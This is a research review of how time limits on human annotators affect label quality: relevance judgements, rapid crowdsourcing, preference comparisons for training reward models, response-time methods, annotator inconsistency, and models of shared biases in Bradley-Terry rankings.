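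Half the questions in this study were matters of opinion. In one task, workers chose which of five emotions best described their impression of a picture. They needed 4.2 seconds before their answers matched their later ones 90% of the time, compared with 2.4 seconds for the question about actions. But workers who wrote their own one-word tag settled on a feeling slightly sooner than on an action (3.5 seconds versus 4.1).

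The same procedure could measure how a viewing limit affects preference comparisons, using each annotator's own unhurried choice as the standard. But annotators might remember their hurried choice and repeat it, which would make the limit look safer than it is. The 68% agreement between two unhurried sessions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also suggests that untimed preferences would be less stable than answers about actions in pictures, so the curve would level off well above 3% however long the limit was.

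### Do limits improve judgements of documents?

Search engine developers need people to judge whether a document is relevant to a topic. As in preference labelling, these annotators have to read and often disagree. Judging relevance is easier in that they read only one document, and a single passage may settle the question.

Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, reported that time limits improved these judgements, and that quality was best when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in full. Workers in the United States and India rated documents at one of four levels of relevance, and Maddalena used Cohen's kappa to measure how well their ratings agreed with an expert's. Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than they would by chance,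 and 1 when they agree completely.

With no time limit, half of the judgements took about 13 seconds or less, and about a fifth took more than 30 seconds. The slowest workers spent around ten minutes on one document. Judgements that took between 5 and 25 seconds agreed best with the expert's. Very fast judgements and many of the slow ones were poor.

In the second experiment, each worker judged two documents with a 30-second limit, then two with 15 seconds, two with 7 and two with 3. The document disappeared at the limit, but workers could answer before or after it disappeared. Three seconds was too short for both American and Indian workers. American workers did about as well with 7 seconds as with 15 (kappa 0.51 and 0.52), but Indian workers did noticeably worse with 7 seconds than with 15 (0.36 and 0.43). The 30-second documents always came first, when workers were still learning the task,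 so the experiment can't show whether 15 seconds is really better than 30.

The third experiment removed that problem by giving workers the same limit throughout, on the same documents earlier workers had judged without a limit. In the fourth, workers had to look at the document for exactly the set time and could not move on early. The table compares the results on the five topics these experiments shared.

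| Time allowed per document | Kappa, United States | Kappa, India |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 25 seconds | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

An ordinary time limit made almost no difference. American workers did very slightly worse with a limit, and Indian workers very slightly better. The exact-time rule, which set both a minimum and a maximum, brought a clearer improvement. It stopped workers from clicking through after three seconds and from getting distracted for ten minutes, and the experiment can't show how much each effect contributed.

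The peak at 25 to 30 seconds is also less precise than it looks. Maddalena kept the total viewing time for each document at 150 seconds, so longer views came with fewer votes: 25 workers at 6 seconds each, five at 30 seconds and three at 50. Having fewer votes could explain some of the decline after 30 seconds. When Maddalena used three workers at every setting, quality rose until about 30 seconds and then levelled off, as in an ordinary speed-accuracy curve. The 0.61 for American workers is also well above the 0.54 at both 25 and 37.5 seconds, which suggests it was partly due to chance.

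So a limit of about half a minute did not visibly harm these judgements, and there is only weak evidence that it helped. Judgement quality was lowest for the two most technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning, and Maddalena suggests that time limits may be less appropriate for subjects like these.

In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) ran a similar experiment in a university laboratory. The 48 participants, nearly all students, each judged 120 news articles, with a limit of 15, 30 or 60 seconds per article. Half the articles were relevant to their topic. When time ran out, the article disappeared, but participants could still answer. For half the articles, they saw only the paragraph that a program had picked as most likely to be relevant.

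Average accuracy was 70% with time limits of 15 and 30 seconds and 72% with a limit of 60 seconds, and the differences were not statistically significant. Rahbariasl and Smucker later published the work as a conference paper, *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019).

The limits changed which mistakes people made. Participants accepted 23% of the irrelevant articles as relevant with 60 seconds and 30% with 15 seconds, a difference far too large to put down to chance. They also seemed to recognise slightly more of the relevant articles when hurried (68% instead of 64%), which kept overall accuracy nearly level. Hurried participants called 49% of the articles relevant and unhurried ones about 44%, which contradicts Rahbariasl's description of participants as more willing to say "relevant" when they had more time.

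Average accuracy can mislead anyone buying labels, because people in a hurry may be right about as often as before and still lean more towards one answer. An article that mentions the right subject but doesn't meet the topic's detailed criteria looks relevant at a glance, and rejecting it may take a closer reading.

The limits were also loose for most participants. They averaged 17 seconds per article with a 60-second limit and 9 seconds with a 15-second limit, though they exceeded the 15-second limit on 18% of the articles. The experiment had no untimed group, so it can't show whether all three limits reduced accuracy. Rahbariasl cites an earlier laboratory study by Smucker and Jethani on the same topics, in which participants spent 27 seconds per document and were right 82% of the time. Those participants judged different documents and had to pass a qualifying test, so time may not explain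 the difference in accuracy.

Shortening the text worked better than shortening the time. Participants took an average of 10.6 seconds to judge a paragraph and 14.9 seconds for a full article, and they were at least as accurate with the paragraph (72% versus 70%). Shortening the text is harder in preference comparisons, because the flaw that matters could be in any paragraph.

### Two arguments, ninety seconds

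In the task closest to a preference comparison, people chose between two competing arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a correct and an incorrect answer to a question about a short story, supporting each argument with quotations from the story. Crowd workers then had to pick the correct answer.

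The workers could read the question for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds to view the arguments, the quotations and the full story, after which everything disappeared and they had 30 more seconds to submit an answer. A missing answer counted as wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for each question and another 40 cents if they were right.

In a pilot with a smaller group, Parrish and colleagues started with a limit of 60 seconds, then gave some questions 90 seconds because several workers said they could not finish the arguments, and finally gave some 120. The longer limits made "virtually no difference in performance", and workers were if anything slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. In the main experiment, workers who spent longer on the task were no more accurate on average.

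These results don't show that a minute is enough, because most of the stories were about 5,000 words long, which takes about 20 minutes to read at the average adult pace. In two minutes, a person could read at most a tenth of the text. All three limits therefore fell in the early, flat part of the reading curve, before most people could have reached the decisive passage. Parrish and colleagues suggest that 120 seconds may have been so short that workers rushed as much as they did with 60.

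Pointing workers to the right part of the story did help. They were right more often when they saw quotations from it than when they had only the full text to search. Adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. About a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments.

Workers also favored arguments that were longer or had more quotations. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the rate at which workers chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, and each extra quotation raised it by 4.2 points. Correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length, so length did not help workers identify the correct answer. Everyone in the main experiment had the same 90 seconds, so it is unclear whether a longer limit would have weakened this tendency.

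### Ten pictures a second

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, went much further than the others. They set a pace that made mistakes unavoidable, told workers to expect them, and corrected the results afterwards.

Workers watched a stream of 100 pictures, each visible for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. In a separate test, people reacted an average of 378 milliseconds after the target appeared, with a standard deviation of 92 milliseconds. A press while the 44th picture is on the screen therefore probably refers to the 40th, but it could easily refer to the 39th or the 41st.

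To find out which picture a worker had reacted to, Krishna and colleagues showed the same pictures to several workers in different random orders. They treated each press as a bell curve of probability centred about 400 milliseconds earlier, which gives some credit to every picture near that moment. If the dog is 40th in one worker's stream and 12th in another's, its neighbours are different each time. Those neighbours get credit only once or twice by chance, while the dog gets it from every worker who noticed it, so the dog ends up with a higher total.

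The ordinary method took three workers 1.7 seconds each, or 5.1 seconds per picture. The fast method took five workers 0.1 seconds each, or 0.5 seconds per picture, about ten times as fast. Precision, the share of chosen pictures that really showed the target, stayed at 97%, but recall, the share of targets that workers found, fell from 96% to 81%. With ten workers, recall returned to 96% and the method was still five times as fast as the ordinary one.

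Recall fell further for more complicated targets, from 94% for dogs to 83% for a person riding a motorcycle and 74% for people eating breakfast. For the image tasks, Krishna and colleagues combined the key presses with an image classifier's estimate of what each picture showed, so some of the repair came from the classifier rather than the human labels.

The method also worked on some short texts. Workers had a quarter of a second per tweet to spot positive ones, and two seconds per article to spot those on a given topic. The articles averaged 105 words, of which a person can read about eight in two seconds. Two workers per article still reached 95% precision and 81% recall, because a few words are often enough to identify an article about housing, though they would rarely be enough to judge its quality.

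Krishna and colleagues could accept lower recall because they were collecting examples, and a missed picture of a dog is easy to replace. In a preference comparison, every pair a developer pays for needs an answer. Whether random ordering corrects an error also depends on the kind of error. It works here because a worker who presses late marks a different wrong picture each time the order changes. If workers miss a false claim because it comes at the end of a long answer, the claim is still at the end after the comparisons are shuffled.

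Some of the remaining errors had a pattern. Of the pictures that workers missed, 72% were unusual examples of their category, so a collection of dog pictures built this way would have plenty of Labradors but too few rare breeds.

### Why the limits had such different effects

The effect of a time limit depends mostly on how it compares with the time the task requires. When people identify dog breeds, performance is still rising steeply with viewing time at a tenth of a second, but the gains have slowed by one second. For relevance judgements, a 30-second limit cuts short only the slowest fifth. Two minutes is enough to read only a small part of a 5,000-word story. When a longer limit brings no improvement, people may already have enough time or still have far too little, and only an untimed group can show which. With a 30-second limit, annotators who need several minutes to compare two long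 responses would be much closer to the story readers than to the relevance judges.

The usual explanation for why a time limit might help is that it reduces distraction. Maddalena argues that too much time may let attention wander or attract lazy workers, and some very slow judgements were poor. Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10H, where 2,425 of 2,543 people took longer on average over the pictures they got wrong than over those they got right. But people also slow down when a picture is hard, and a limit would not make it easier. A limit improves labels only to the extent that wasted time caused the mistakes, and kappa barely changed under Maddalena's ordinary limits, which suggests that this effect is small.

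Researchers also differ in how they count late answers. Maddalena and Rahbariasl accepted them, while Cheng and colleagues counted them as errors. Lim and colleagues applied a hypothetical deadline to the response times in CIFAR-10H and marked every slower answer as wrong. Accuracy rose quickly as the deadline grew longer, then levelled off. They call this a worst case, since some of the people who missed the deadline would have answered correctly if they had needed to hurry.

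Missing labels usually harm a reward model less than wrong ones. Suppose a deadline leaves 20 of 100 comparisons unanswered, and annotators get 72 of the other 80 right. Counting the blanks as errors gives an error rate of 28%, but only 10% of the labels used to train the reward model are wrong. The blanks waste money but don't distort what the model learns, unless they fall mostly on one kind of pair, such as the longest answers.

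The effect of a time limit also depends on how difficult the task is. When Krishna and colleagues asked workers to react to pictures that did not contain a dog, recall at a tenth of a second per picture fell from 94% to 31%. They had to slow the stream to half a second per picture to bring recall back to 90%. A dog catches the eye, but workers have to search the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. Similarly, an annotator can notice clumsy writing in a few seconds but has to read the whole answer to know that it contains no false claims.

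## How long do preference annotators take, and are their quick labels worse?

Without a time limit, annotators can spend several minutes comparing two long answers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* reports an average of 419 seconds per comparison. This excludes unusually long times, so breaks and distractions probably don't explain it. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the average was 455 seconds, only 9% more. The researchers attribute the small difference to the effort already needed to choose a response, which involved reading a deliberately difficult query and two long responses. If they are right, annotators spend nearly all of the seven minutes reading and thinking, and a time limit can save money only by reducing that time.

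*PRD* (2023), a paper on using language models to judge each other's answers, gives a time of six to ten minutes for a crowd task in which people compared answers and explained their choices. A task could contain several comparisons, so each may have taken much less time.

### Timers, quotas and pay

Some commercial projects give people much less time. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reports accounts from six contractors who assessed answers from Bard, Gemini's forerunner, for suppliers such as Appen and Accenture. Internal documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing answers. One contractor had to compare two answers about a Florida law for helpfulness and relevance. Under the guidelines, contractors were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and did not need to do a rigorous fact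 check to rate helpfulness.

Two years later Varsha Bansal of the Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, another Google supplier. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who is quoted in her article, reposted it in full (Casilli, 2025, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*). One woman started with 30 minutes per task, but six months later she had 15 minutes to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another had ten minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day. A third was initially told that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

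At 240 words a minute, reading two 500-word responses takes just over four minutes. Cutting the timer from 30 minutes to 15 would still let an annotator read everything, but would reduce the time for checking facts and deciding from about 26 minutes to 11. A three-minute deadline would be too short to read both responses once. The errors annotators miss with a 15-minute limit should mostly be false claims that sound plausible, but with three minutes they could also miss obvious faults near the end of the second response.

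One Appen contractor told Alba that an automated system flagged people for taking too long, but Google denied this. Google also told both reporters that the ratings do not directly affect its models, so contractors may have been measuring the quality of answers instead of supplying labels for a reward model. Both articles rely on people willing to complain to a journalist, and neither compares contractors' labels before and after a deadline became tighter. The articles are good evidence that timers exist in this kind of work, but they can't show how much the timers lower its quality.

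These contractors earned an hourly wage, starting at $14 for some who worked on Bard and $16 at GlobalLogic, so the pressure to work fast came from timers and supervisors. Paying per task creates that pressure even without timers or supervisors. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) paid people on a Chinese crowd-work platform about $4 for each accepted survey of 20 conversations. Someone who finished a survey in 15 minutes instead of 30 earned about $16 an hour instead of $8.

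For each conversation, annotators decided whether an assistant should look information up again or answer directly after three different lengths of time. To screen out careless answers, the researchers rejected surveys in which an annotator wanted a new lookup after a short gap but not after a long one, since that makes no sense. This rule catches random clicking, but someone who chose the same option every time without reading would have passed and earned more per hour than a careful annotator.

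Job insecurity may also make people rush. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) reports that contractors also complained of opaque dismissals. Someone who doesn't know what leads to dismissal has a reason to work fast even when they aren't being timed.

### Why quick labels can look better than they are

If annotators set their own pace, a buyer could time each label and compare the quick ones with the slow ones. This comparison can easily mislead the buyer about what a time limit would do, because people decide quickly when a pair is easy.

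The drift-diffusion model predicts how much faster they decide. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard formula for the average decision time. In terms of the Bradley-Terry reward gap, it becomes

average time = T₀ × tanh(g/2) / (g/2)

where g is the gap between the two rewards and T₀ is the average time for two outputs of equal value. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the average time is close to T₀ for small gaps and falls steadily as the gap widens. The formula covers only the time spent deciding. Reading time comes on top.

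Suppose T₀ is 100 seconds and annotators judge equal numbers of pairs with reward gaps of 1 and 4. The table shows the model's predictions with no time limit and with a 60-second limit. Under the limit, annotators work at their usual pace until time runs out, then pick whichever output is ahead.

| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, no limit | 92 seconds | 48 seconds | 70 seconds |
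| Correct, no limit | 73% | 98% | 86% |
| Decisions that take more than 60 seconds | 58% | 26% | 42% |
| Correct, 60-second limit | 65% | 94% | 79% |

With no limit, 89% of the labels given within 60 seconds are correct, compared with 81% of the slower ones. In the model, a 60-second limit lowers overall accuracy from 86% to 79%, so a buyer can't use the 89% figure to predict accuracy under the limit.

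The 89% figure is correct, but it comes from a different mix of pairs. Nearly two-thirds of the quick labels are for the pair with the wide gap, which annotators would usually get right at any speed. A time limit cuts off slower decisions, most of which are about close pairs.

A buyer could get labels that are 89% correct by letting annotators finish and then discarding every label that took more than a minute. But that would waste 42% of the labels and more than half of the annotators' time, and it would leave the reward model with fewer examples of close pairs. A time limit saves that time but keeps the labels from interrupted decisions, which are less accurate than they would have been if the annotators had finished.

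In real data, response times depend on more than the size of the gap. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that they also vary with how fast each annotator works and how complicated the task is. A slow label may come from a careful reader, a distracted one or someone with a long text to get through. These influences can offset each other, so finding no relationship between speed and quality wouldn't prove that a time limit is safe.

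According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million preference comparisons for its chat models in 14 weekly batches. Annotators became more efficient with practice, but Meta also gave them longer conversations to judge. The models that produced the responses improved, and the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply. Average labeling times could therefore have risen or fallen between the first batch and the last even if annotators worked just as carefully throughout.

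As the models improve and more pairs become close, a fixed time limit that seemed generous in a pilot will cut off a growing share of decisions. In the example above, a 60-second limit interrupts 26% of decisions about the pair with the wide gap and 58% of those about the close pair. The extra errors will matter most on pairs that look equal but aren't.

Randomly assigning different viewing-time limits to the same pairs would separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty. Milosavljevic and colleagues' snack experiment came closest, but it varied the instructions rather than the viewing time.

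### Response time as a measure of preference strength

Several research groups have tried to make reward models more accurate by recording annotators' response times. Their results also show what a buyer of labels may lose by limiting viewing time.

A single choice shows which output an annotator preferred but not by how much. Repeating the comparison helps less when the reward gap is large. With a gap of 4, 98.2% of annotators choose the better output, and with a gap of 6, 99.8% do, so it takes hundreds of labels to tell the two gaps apart. The average times differ much more. In the example above, annotators took an average of 48 seconds with the gap of 4 and 33 seconds with the gap of 6.

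Combining choices with times can also show how strong a preference is. If a vote for the better output counts as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1, the average vote is 0.46 for the pair with a reward gap of 1 and 0.96 for the pair with a gap of 4. Judged by votes alone, the second preference looks about twice as strong. Dividing each average vote by the average time for that pair gives 0.005 and 0.020 per second, a fourfold difference that matches the reward gaps. In the drift-diffusion model, this ratio of vote to time is always proportional to the reward gap.

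Preference datasets rarely have enough labels for each pair to calculate reliable averages. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train one model to predict the average time for a pair from its content and another to make a rough first estimate of the reward gap. They then fit the final reward model by minimising the average of

(Y − (T − t) × r₁ − r × t)²

Here Y is the choice, written as +1 or −1, T is the time the annotator took, t is the predicted average time, r₁ is the rough estimate of the gap and r is the final one. Rearranging the expression inside the brackets gives Y − T × r₁ + t × (r₁ − r). Because t is multiplied by the difference between the two estimates, a mistake in t has very little effect when the estimates are close. This matters because response times are hard to predict.

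Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple linear rewards, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially as reward gaps get larger, but grows much more slowly when response times are also used. They also tested their method, which uses both choices and response times, on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images generated by AI from text prompts. It estimated rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, and picked better images in 10,000 new comparisons. However, a program simulated both the choices and the response times, using the drift-diffusion model and the scores of an existing reward model. The experiment therefore confirms that the method works when people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but doesn't test that assumption.

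ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of each annotator's response times. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones, so it makes no difference if one person takes twice as long as another on every comparison. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

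The simulations also show that using raw response times can be worse than ignoring them. Kaufmann and colleagues gave each simulated group of comparisons its own pace and trained on 50 comparisons at a time. When the drift-diffusion model generated the choices, ordinary training, which ignores response times, predicted 76.3% of new choices correctly, and ResponseRank predicted 77.7%. Accuracy fell to 69.9% when all the times were ranked together despite the differences in pace.

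Kaufmann and colleagues then tried real response times from MultiPref, a text dataset that, unlike most, records them. It has 227 annotators and four labels for each comparison. Response times did not improve the reward model, probably because MultiPref annotators also rated the strength of their preference, judged several qualities separately and gave reasons, all of which added to the recorded time. Agreement among the four annotators was a much better guide to preference strength. Using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using annotators' own ratings of their preference as slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

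Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate the average preference of annotators with different tastes. If two people slightly prefer A and a third strongly prefers B, A wins the vote even though the average preference may favour B. Choices alone can't reveal this when each person answers only once and anonymously. They give more weight to quick choices and almost none to very slow ones, and prove that the weighted result approaches the true average preference as the data grow. They assume in the proof that everyone requires the same amount of evidence before choosing.

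They tested this on real choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. The aim was to estimate how much the group cared, on average, about the amount and the delay. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean the estimate had exactly the right balance between the two. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, while those that also used response times reached 0.998. Both are close to 1, and the benchmark itself came from a model of each person's choices, so the practical gain on this simple problem was small.

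Sun and colleagues wanted a reward model that could adapt to a new group of people after seeing a few of their choices, without retraining. In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model, using response times raised accuracy for an unfamiliar group from 69.4% to 87.5%. For groups like those in the training data, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

They also used real choices by 42 people between pairs of foods, where choosing a pair gave an even chance of getting either food in it. After 16 examples from a new group, the model predicted 63.1% of that group's other choices correctly without response times and 70.5% with them. After four examples, response times raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5%.

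Real response times have helped with choices about money and food, where the whole question fits on a screen and people only have to choose. They did not help in the one test with long texts. Simpler annotation forms might change that, but when people read for several minutes, text length and reading speed may still hide most of the effect of preference strength on response time.

### What a limit cuts off

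A time limit removes the long response times that would identify close pairs. Without a limit, the close pair in the earlier example takes 92 seconds on average and the other pair takes 48. A 60-second limit reduces these averages to 50 and 40 seconds, and a 30-second limit reduces them to 29 and 27. At 30 seconds, 85% of the decisions about the close pair and 67% of those about the other reach the limit. These decisions all have the same recorded time, so a method like ResponseRank cannot put them in order.

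Dividing votes by times is less distorted by a moderate time limit. With a 60-second limit, it would make the second preference appear about 3.6 times as strong as the first, close to the true figure of four. This works only if annotators keep to their normal pace until the limit, but people in the laboratory experiments with deadlines did not.

Capping the recorded time after an annotator has finished is much less harmful than interrupting them. Sawarni and colleagues cap times in part of their mathematical analysis, replacing any very long time with a large fixed maximum. The annotator has still given the choice as much thought as they wanted, and the resulting error shrinks quickly as the maximum rises. A buyer who worries about people leaving their desks could also cap the recorded times, without putting a timer on the screen.

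Under a viewing limit, the time annotators take after the text disappears will partly reflect how hard the text is to remember. For a long response, this time may be a poor measure of how strongly they prefer it.

A buyer can use long response times to identify pairs that might need a second annotator or an expert, even if the times are never used to train a reward model. Under a tight limit, nearly every pair takes the maximum time, so the buyer has to find the hard pairs another way, for example by paying for several votes on every pair.

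### Labels that were weak before any time limit

Many unhurried labels are unreliable, which makes them an imperfect baseline for judging hurried ones. When annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgements, their "slightly better" ratings were so inconsistent that the researchers tested reward models only on pairs where the annotator had first rated one response "much better".

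Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistencies in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people give scores instead of choosing between two outputs. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In it, a user wrote "Hello" and the assistant offered to help. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

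In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of annotators also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points lower on average than those from the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

That is nearly one prompt in five, but some of the original verdicts may have been right, since removing annotators at random would also change some close votes. The rating scale may partly explain the link between inconsistency and leniency, because someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 will look both strict and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model would be better without the inconsistent annotators.

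Screening people in advance would not easily solve the problem. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, and inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues think many of these annotators made up a view on the spot, influenced by the wording or whatever came to mind first.

Some commercial practices make such labels more likely. According to the article that Casilli reposted, Google told contractors in December 2024 that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One contractor had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, and said he had "no knowledge" of either. With twice the time, he might be able to look something up, but he still would not be competent to judge the answers.

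More time for discussion doesn't necessarily help either. At GlobalLogic, contractors whose ratings differed met to agree on one, and a participant said the more domineering person would bully the other into changing their answer. Ratings that match after such a meeting no longer reflect two independent judgements.

If many labels are weak from the start, overall accuracy understates the harm a time limit does. Suppose that 30% of labels express no preference and are right half the time, however long annotators have. If the other 70% behave like the labels in the earlier example, a 60-second limit lowers their accuracy from 86% to 79%, a loss of more than six percentage points. Accuracy across the whole dataset falls by only about four points, from 75% to 71%.

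Pairs on which annotators have a clear and repeatable preference supply most of what a reward model can learn, so a pilot study of a time limit should report the limit's effect on those pairs separately. For other pairs, a shorter limit may be a reasonable way to save time, but it may be better still to leave them out or offer a "no preference" option.

The inconsistent scores in PluriHarms leaned towards leniency, which is more worrying than the size of the inconsistency because extra votes don't correct errors that annotators share. Ghafouri and colleagues say that time pressure encourages snap judgements, and if those also lean towards leniency, a time limit would make many annotators miss the same harmful content. Their data compare different people, though, and nobody varied how much time those people had.

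## Are hurried errors random or shared?

A vote among several annotators can correct random errors, but it tends to confirm shared ones. Experiments on hurried judgement have found both kinds. When people can take in all the material at a glance and no quick cue favours the wrong answer, haste mostly adds random errors. When a quick cue does favour the wrong answer, such as a confident argument, many people make the same mistake. In several experiments, that mistake became more common when people had less time.

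No known experiment has varied the viewing time for comparisons of AI answers and measured how much more raters relied on length, formatting or tone when they had less time. For long texts, the argument that hurried raters share errors is based on a mathematical model and on experiments with other material.

### Attention and pull

Xing's model, which appeared briefly at the start, allows for both kinds of error:

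log-odds of choosing A over B = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the reward gap on full reflection, β is attention and η is the pull towards one output.

The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of the information it requires. If the cost of information doubles, β halves. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula and doesn't claim that annotators follow it exactly. A viewing limit plausibly raises this cost, since checking anything uses up scarce seconds.

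If β is the same for every pair and η is always zero, a time limit only shrinks the log-odds, just as lower decision boundaries do, and all the extra errors are random.

A constant pull toward one response, however, can reverse the majority. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but B is longer and its length adds 0.6 to the log-odds of choosing it. With β at 1, A is ahead by 0.4 and 60% of annotators choose it. With β at 0.5, A's quality advantage shrinks to 0.5, which is less than the pull of length, and only 48% choose A. The majority reverses because the time limit weakens the effect of quality while the effect of length stays the same.

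A reward model can learn a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for longer outputs, without the error showing in its fit or its predictions. If length adds a fixed bonus to how good each output seems to annotators, the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels perfectly by adding that bonus to the output's reward. The scores then predict annotators' choices well, even on new pairs, because the annotators who judge those pairs share the preference.

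### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Attention can also differ from pair to pair. A one-minute limit leaves plenty of time to read two short answers but very little to read two long ones. In MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues found that annotators generally took longer over longer texts, with a median correlation of 0.47 between length and response time. If every pair has the same limit, the limit probably reduces attention most on the longest pairs.

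Xing shows that uneven attention can put outputs in the wrong order even when there is no pull and most annotators choose the better output in every pair. In the example, outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds of choosing the better output are ε for A against B, ε for A against C, and 5ε for B against C, where ε is a small positive number. Annotators easily see that B is better than C but barely notice that A is better than either.

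The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce these numbers. Under the model, if A beats B by ε and B beats C by 5ε, A should beat C by 6ε, but in the votes it wins by only ε. Xing proves that a set of scores can match the log-odds exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Here the sum around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε.

Training settles on a compromise. When the log-odds are small and annotators compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores are close to those that minimise

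(r_A − r_B − ε)² + (r_A − ε)² + (r_B − 5ε)²

with C's score fixed at zero. Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε. The solution is r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3, so B ranks above A.

The ranking is also wrong for larger values of ε. The table shows the case where ε is 0.4, with scores from an exact fit (0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C).

| Pair, better output first | True gap | Attention (β) | Annotators who choose the better output | Share the fitted scores predict |
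|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

When annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by their total wins. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins 40 against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128. B comes first because annotators could easily see what was wrong with C.

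Collecting more votes and training on all of them would not correct the order, since the percentages would stay the same. Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice would correct it, because A would then win both its comparisons. Majority voting can therefore repair the effects of uneven attention as long as each majority is right, but it cannot correct a pull strong enough to reverse a majority.

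### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing calls the two kinds of hard comparison described earlier "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Xing argues that comparisons with a hidden difference matter most for AI safety.

The votes alone can't show which kind a pair is. Suppose 62% of annotators choose A, which means log-odds of 0.5. A might be better by 0.5 with β at 1, better by 2 with β at 0.25, or worse by 1 with β at 0.5 and a pull of 1 in A's favour. All three cases give the same votes, and Xing proves that neither collecting more labels nor using a larger reward model would help distinguish them. A developer would need other information, such as how the votes change when annotators have more time.

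Even without a pull, low attention makes labels much less informative. Xing derives a lower limit on the number of labels needed to find out which output is better:

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

Here δ is the size of the true gap and α is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong output. With a gap of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, a developer needs at least 13 labels if β is 1 and at least 208 if β is 0.25. Cutting attention to a quarter multiplies the number of labels by 16 because β is squared. These errors are random, so votes can correct them, but it may take a great many.

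### Signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for inconsistent loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The dataset had 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. After Xing excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 non-tie votes, 15,001 votes remained, covering 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

Some inconsistency will appear by chance in any finite set of votes. To find out how much, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes. Inconsistent loops accounted for an average of 2.5% of the variation in log-odds in the simulated votes, and 4.2% in the real ones. Fewer than 1% of the simulations were as inconsistent as the real data (p = 0.008).

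The result suggests that no single score per model can fully explain the votes, but the effect is small and has other possible causes. Each model's votes cover many prompts and many people, so a loop could appear because one model is good at coding and another at poetry, or because the people who compared one pair had different tastes from those who compared another. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06).

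The breakdown by topic gives mixed support to the attention account. Excess inconsistency was largest for coding prompts, where answers are hard to check, and smaller for creative writing, although there were too few votes for a reliable test. Mathematics prompts showed none, even though those answers also take effort to check. Nobody varied how long voters looked at the answers, so the votes can't show what a time limit would do.

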